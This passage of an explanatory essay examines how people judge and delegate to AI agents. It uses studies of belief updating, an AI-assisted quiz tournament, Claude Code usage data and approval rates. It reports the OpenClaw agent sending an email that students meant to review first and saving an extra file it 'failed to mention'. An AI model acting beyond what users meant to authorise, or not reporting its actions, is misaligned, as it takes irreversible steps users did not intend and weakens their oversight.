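Delegating the searches gains Karl two correct jobs, but then delegating the changes too loses him six. The best and worst rows both show 50% delegation, so a survey of how much he delegates could not distinguish them. He might still prefer to delegate everything if the time saved made up for the extra mistakes, as in the earlier break-even calculations, but he can only judge that if he knows which jobs the agent does well.

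### How beliefs carry over between tasks

People often use one AI system for many tasks and may judge it as a whole. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this with 240 US adults, who each did ten rounds of each of three tasks with the same simulated AI. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on whether a sentence was grammatical, 60% on planning a day trip, and 90% on pictures.

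In each round, participants either answered on their own or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also rated their confidence in their own ability. The tasks came in random order, and participants could earn a bonus for performing well.

People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they hold that people should form a fresh estimate for an unrelated task. That standard is strict, since Karl could reasonably take an agent's skill at planning trips as some evidence that it can also read cancellation terms.

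Some of this carry-over probably reflects people's general optimism about AI, which would raise their estimates for every task. Initial estimates were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same person, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant. However, this test had only two observations per person and probably understates the effect.

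The random order allows a cleaner comparison. For every 10 percentage points of additional AI accuracy in the previous task, people's initial estimate for the next task was about 0.9 points higher. Having just done the 90% task rather than the 30% task would therefore raise the initial estimate by about 5 points. Experience with one task seems to affect expectations of another, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

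### How people update their beliefs

The study also compared how far people changed their estimates with how far Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says they should have. The calculation treats a belief about accuracy as though it rested on a certain number of answers the person had already seen:

1. Karl begins by estimating that the agent is right 60% of the time.
2. He says that one correct answer would raise his estimate to 64% and one wrong answer would lower it to 54%. This implies that his belief carries the weight of nine earlier answers, 5.4 of them correct. One more correct answer would make 6.4 out of 10, and one more wrong answer would leave 5.4 out of 10.
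3. After each real answer, his estimate should change by (outcome − current estimate) / (n + t). The outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the weight of his initial belief (here 9), and t is the number of answers he has now seen.
4. If the first answer is wrong, the change is (0 − 60) / (9 + 1), or −6 points, which takes him to 54%. If the second is correct, the change is (100 − 54) / (9 + 2), or about 4.2 points, which takes him to 58.2%.

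Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required (0.52 of the distance in the main analysis). If the agent got three of ten answers right, Karl would lower his estimate from 60% to about 44% under the rule. At the participants' average rate, he would lower it only to about 52%, far above the true 30%.

The rule used people's own predictions about how they would react, so participants changed their minds less than they had said they would. Some of these predictions made no sense, such as expecting a correct answer to lower one's estimate. The main analysis excluded such cases and used 3,430 changes. Less strict versions of the analysis gave similar results, from 0.47 to 0.49. Even usable predictions contain some error, which would make people look more cautious than they were.

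The study's model predicts that someone who lets the AI answer half of the time would delegate about 64% of the time if they thought the AI 30 points more accurate but felt equally sure of themselves. If their confidence in themselves rose by 30 points instead, they would delegate about 39% of the time.

Karl could therefore keep delegating booking changes for some time after the agent starts getting them wrong. He would also learn more slowly than the participants, because they saw the correct answer after every round, while he may never find out if the agent overlooks a better flat.

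Biswas and colleagues examined what led people to delegate, not whether each decision paid off. A quiz tournament offers better evidence on that.

### Relying too little and too much in a quiz

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 experienced quiz players compete in nine teams over 24 matches. Before playing, each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The agents had nicknames that hid which models they used, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so teams had to learn from experience which ones were good.

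In one part of each match, a moderator read a question whose clues became easier, and any player or AI could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and barred all its members from answering that question. Teams could not see an AI's answer before it interrupted, but they could mute it for the rest of the match. One AI heard a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

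The researchers recorded 387 decisions about letting an AI answer unseen. Some caution was justified, since 29.4% of the AIs' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. The teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect knowledge of the questions and the AIs' behaviour.

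Teams were less good at timing, and muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted it too late 73% of the time, when it might already have lost them points, and too early 18% of the time, by about ten questions on average. These figures are approximate. The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which isn't possible if the other figures are right.

In another part of the match, teams gave their own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

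| Situation | Mistake | How often teams made it |
|---|---|---|
| The team was wrong and an AI offered the right answer | The team relied too little and did not adopt it | 3.7% |
| The team was right and an AI was wrong | The team relied too much and switched to a wrong answer | 1.5% |
| The team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other was right | The team relied too little and did not adopt the right answer | 60.7% |

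These rates are from the published version by Gor and colleagues. Their preprint gives slightly higher rates (3.9%, 1.7% and 64.5%) and shows that the last is based on only 31 cases. The pattern is still plausible, because agreement from one AI can make a wrong answer look well supported.

Working with AI raised the teams' accuracy from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given an accuracy of only 77.6%.

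However, the low error rates may owe less to good judgement than they seem to. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of its answer, and it adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases. A team with no answer has little to lose by accepting a guess. It is harder to give up an answer one believes in, and in the preprint, teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a right one in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Teams also gave up a correct answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases in which neither AI agreed with it.

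When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, even though signs that the AI had understood the question were a better guide to whether it was right. Similarly, an agent could win Karl's trust by quoting a cancellation policy it had misunderstood.

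These players were experts who enjoyed the game, and they learned the right answers quickly. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's, and the question writers deliberately exploited AI weaknesses. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people misjudge a current booking agent, but the two parts of the match resemble two ways of using such an agent. Karl can let it book a flat without checking its choice and withdraw that permission after a bad experience, or he can read its proposal before it books, which gives him a chance to reject a bad choice.

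### Delegation regret

An agent can also do a job well but do more than the user wanted. The quiz teams knew their AI could only answer questions, but the OpenClaw agent that students used at Virginia Tech could write files and send messages.

Delegation regret arises when the agent does something the user did not mean to authorise. This can happen even when the agent follows the user's literal instructions. The student who told OpenClaw to send the email meant something closer to "send it once I have seen it".

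Five tasks set by Pochampally and colleagues show how this differs from doubts about quality. Students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wished it had asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
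| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment check the most serious task because an error could lead a student to submit the wrong file for a grade. Yet students felt the least need for the agent to ask first on this task. The agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material, so students could check its answer before submitting anything. In the email task, the agent took the last step itself, and a professor would see the result.

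High stakes alone therefore don't explain the regret. The email was both impossible to take back and visible to someone else, so the study can't show which mattered more. All the students also did the tasks in the same order. They knew that the email went to a test account, and might have been more uncomfortable if it had gone to a real professor.

Students could also feel regret after the agent did something harmless without mentioning it. When planning the two days, OpenClaw displayed the schedule and also saved it as a file, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that the agent had created an additional file and "failed to mention" it.

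The students were at most partly to blame for the email. They could have asked for a draft and sent it themselves, but that remedy only works once people know where an agent is likely to go further than they want. A general-purpose agent can do so many things that users can't foresee and forbid each one. The study also assigned them the task of drafting and sending the email, so some of the gap came from the study rather than from their own choice of what to delegate.

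After the sessions, none of the students said they would be unwilling to use OpenClaw. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which is too short to show whether people learn to give clearer limits or get used to agents that act without asking.

### What changes after hundreds of sessions

Companies that make agents can follow users for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can set it to approve every action automatically.

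| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve individual actions less often than new users do, and they interrupt the agent more. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed.

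This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are more watchful. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Someone who uses automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if the user caught fewer mistakes overall.

Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed.

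Anthropic acknowledges two further explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, because people who had bad experiences may have given up before then.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned to use the agent better, but the agent also improved, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the change came from the users.

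Another of the company's reports, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It examines how much users knew about the subject of their task, rather than how long they had used the agent. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when asking for an accounting script.

| | Novices | Experts |
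|---|---|---|
| Typical number of agent actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
| Sessions with verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

A session counts as a success if the user achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of all their sessions, while users with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

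People who know a subject well can therefore hand over more work at once and still get good results, as one would expect if they delegate wisely. But Claude itself rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Programming is also easier to check than many other jobs because a developer can run tests, whereas Karl can't test a holiday flat before his family arrives.

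### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

Users who approve actions one at a time rarely refuse. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), another commentary on Anthropic's data, puts the rate for individual commands at 97% and argues that users now rubber-stamp confirmation requests.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people rely on an agent wisely. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 would do harm. Karl reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Ines doesn't read them and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but Ines lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful ones on average.

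Telling them apart requires knowing which requests they refused. Knowing how long they looked at each request would also help, although an expert can sometimes recognise a safe command in a second.

*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* reports that users reject a plan for a whole job more readily than a single command. This suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is large enough to be worth considering. But plans may also contain more to object to, so the difference does not prove that users read them more carefully.

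### Learning or complacency

Users who approve fewer actions themselves may have learned where the agent is reliable, or they may have become complacent, checking less than its mistakes warrant because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Either would produce the increase in automatic approval that Anthropic found.

Counting the errors that users catch isn't enough to tell whether they rely on an agent wisely. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 tasks, and a user who checks every task catches eight of them. The agent then improves to two errors in 100 tasks, and the user checks only 40 tasks, still catching 80% of the errors in those. On average, the user now catches about 0.6 of the two errors, so about 1.4 get through instead of two, with 60 fewer checks. Taken alone, the fall in the share of errors caught, from 80% to 32%, would look like complacency.

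Whether checking the agent's work less was wise depends on how much harm the remaining errors do. If they only affect the wording of a polite email, the user has probably learned to save effort, but the skipped checks were worth making if one of the errors deletes the family's photos.

| What to examine | If users have learned | If users have become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Which checks they drop | Mainly those on steps where errors are rare or easy to undo | Checks of every kind, including on payments and deletions |
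| Which actions they refuse or interrupt | Mostly actions that really were wrong | Wrong actions hardly more often than others |
| What they do when the task is unfamiliar or the agent gets worse | They soon check more | They keep checking as little until the damage is visible |
| What unchecked errors cost | Less than the checks would have | More than the checks would have |

Ordinary usage logs contain only some of this information. They show that a user approved a command, but often not whether the command was a mistake. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code records with productivity data from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Such data can show whether less supervised sessions lead to more finished work, but they are less suited to finding unnoticed security flaws.

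A better study would follow the same people from their first sessions to their several hundredth, so that the results wouldn't change merely because dissatisfied users had left. It would compare similar tasks, to separate the effect of experience from the effect of users attempting more ambitious work. Independent reviewers would examine a random sample of the agent's actions, including those the user never looked at.

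People who choose automatic approval may differ from those who don't, so researchers could randomly switch it on for some consenting users and off for others, only for actions that are easy to undo. They could also plant harmless errors to see whether experienced users still catch them, though such tests can overstate how watchful people normally are.

The most informative moment may be just after an agent changes. In the updating model described above, each new answer counts for less as the user gains experience. Suppose Karl again starts at 60% with the weight of nine earlier answers, then sees 50 correct answers in a row. If he follows the rule exactly, he will now estimate the agent's accuracy at about 94%. One wrong answer would lower this estimate by only 1.6 points, whereas at the start it would have lowered it by 6.

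That is sensible if the agent is the same as before. But if an update has made it worse at reading cancellation terms, or Karl has moved from flights to holiday rentals, his 50 good experiences no longer fully apply. He may then trust the agent too much without having been careless, because he judged the old agent's reliability correctly but is applying that judgment to a different agent or a different job.
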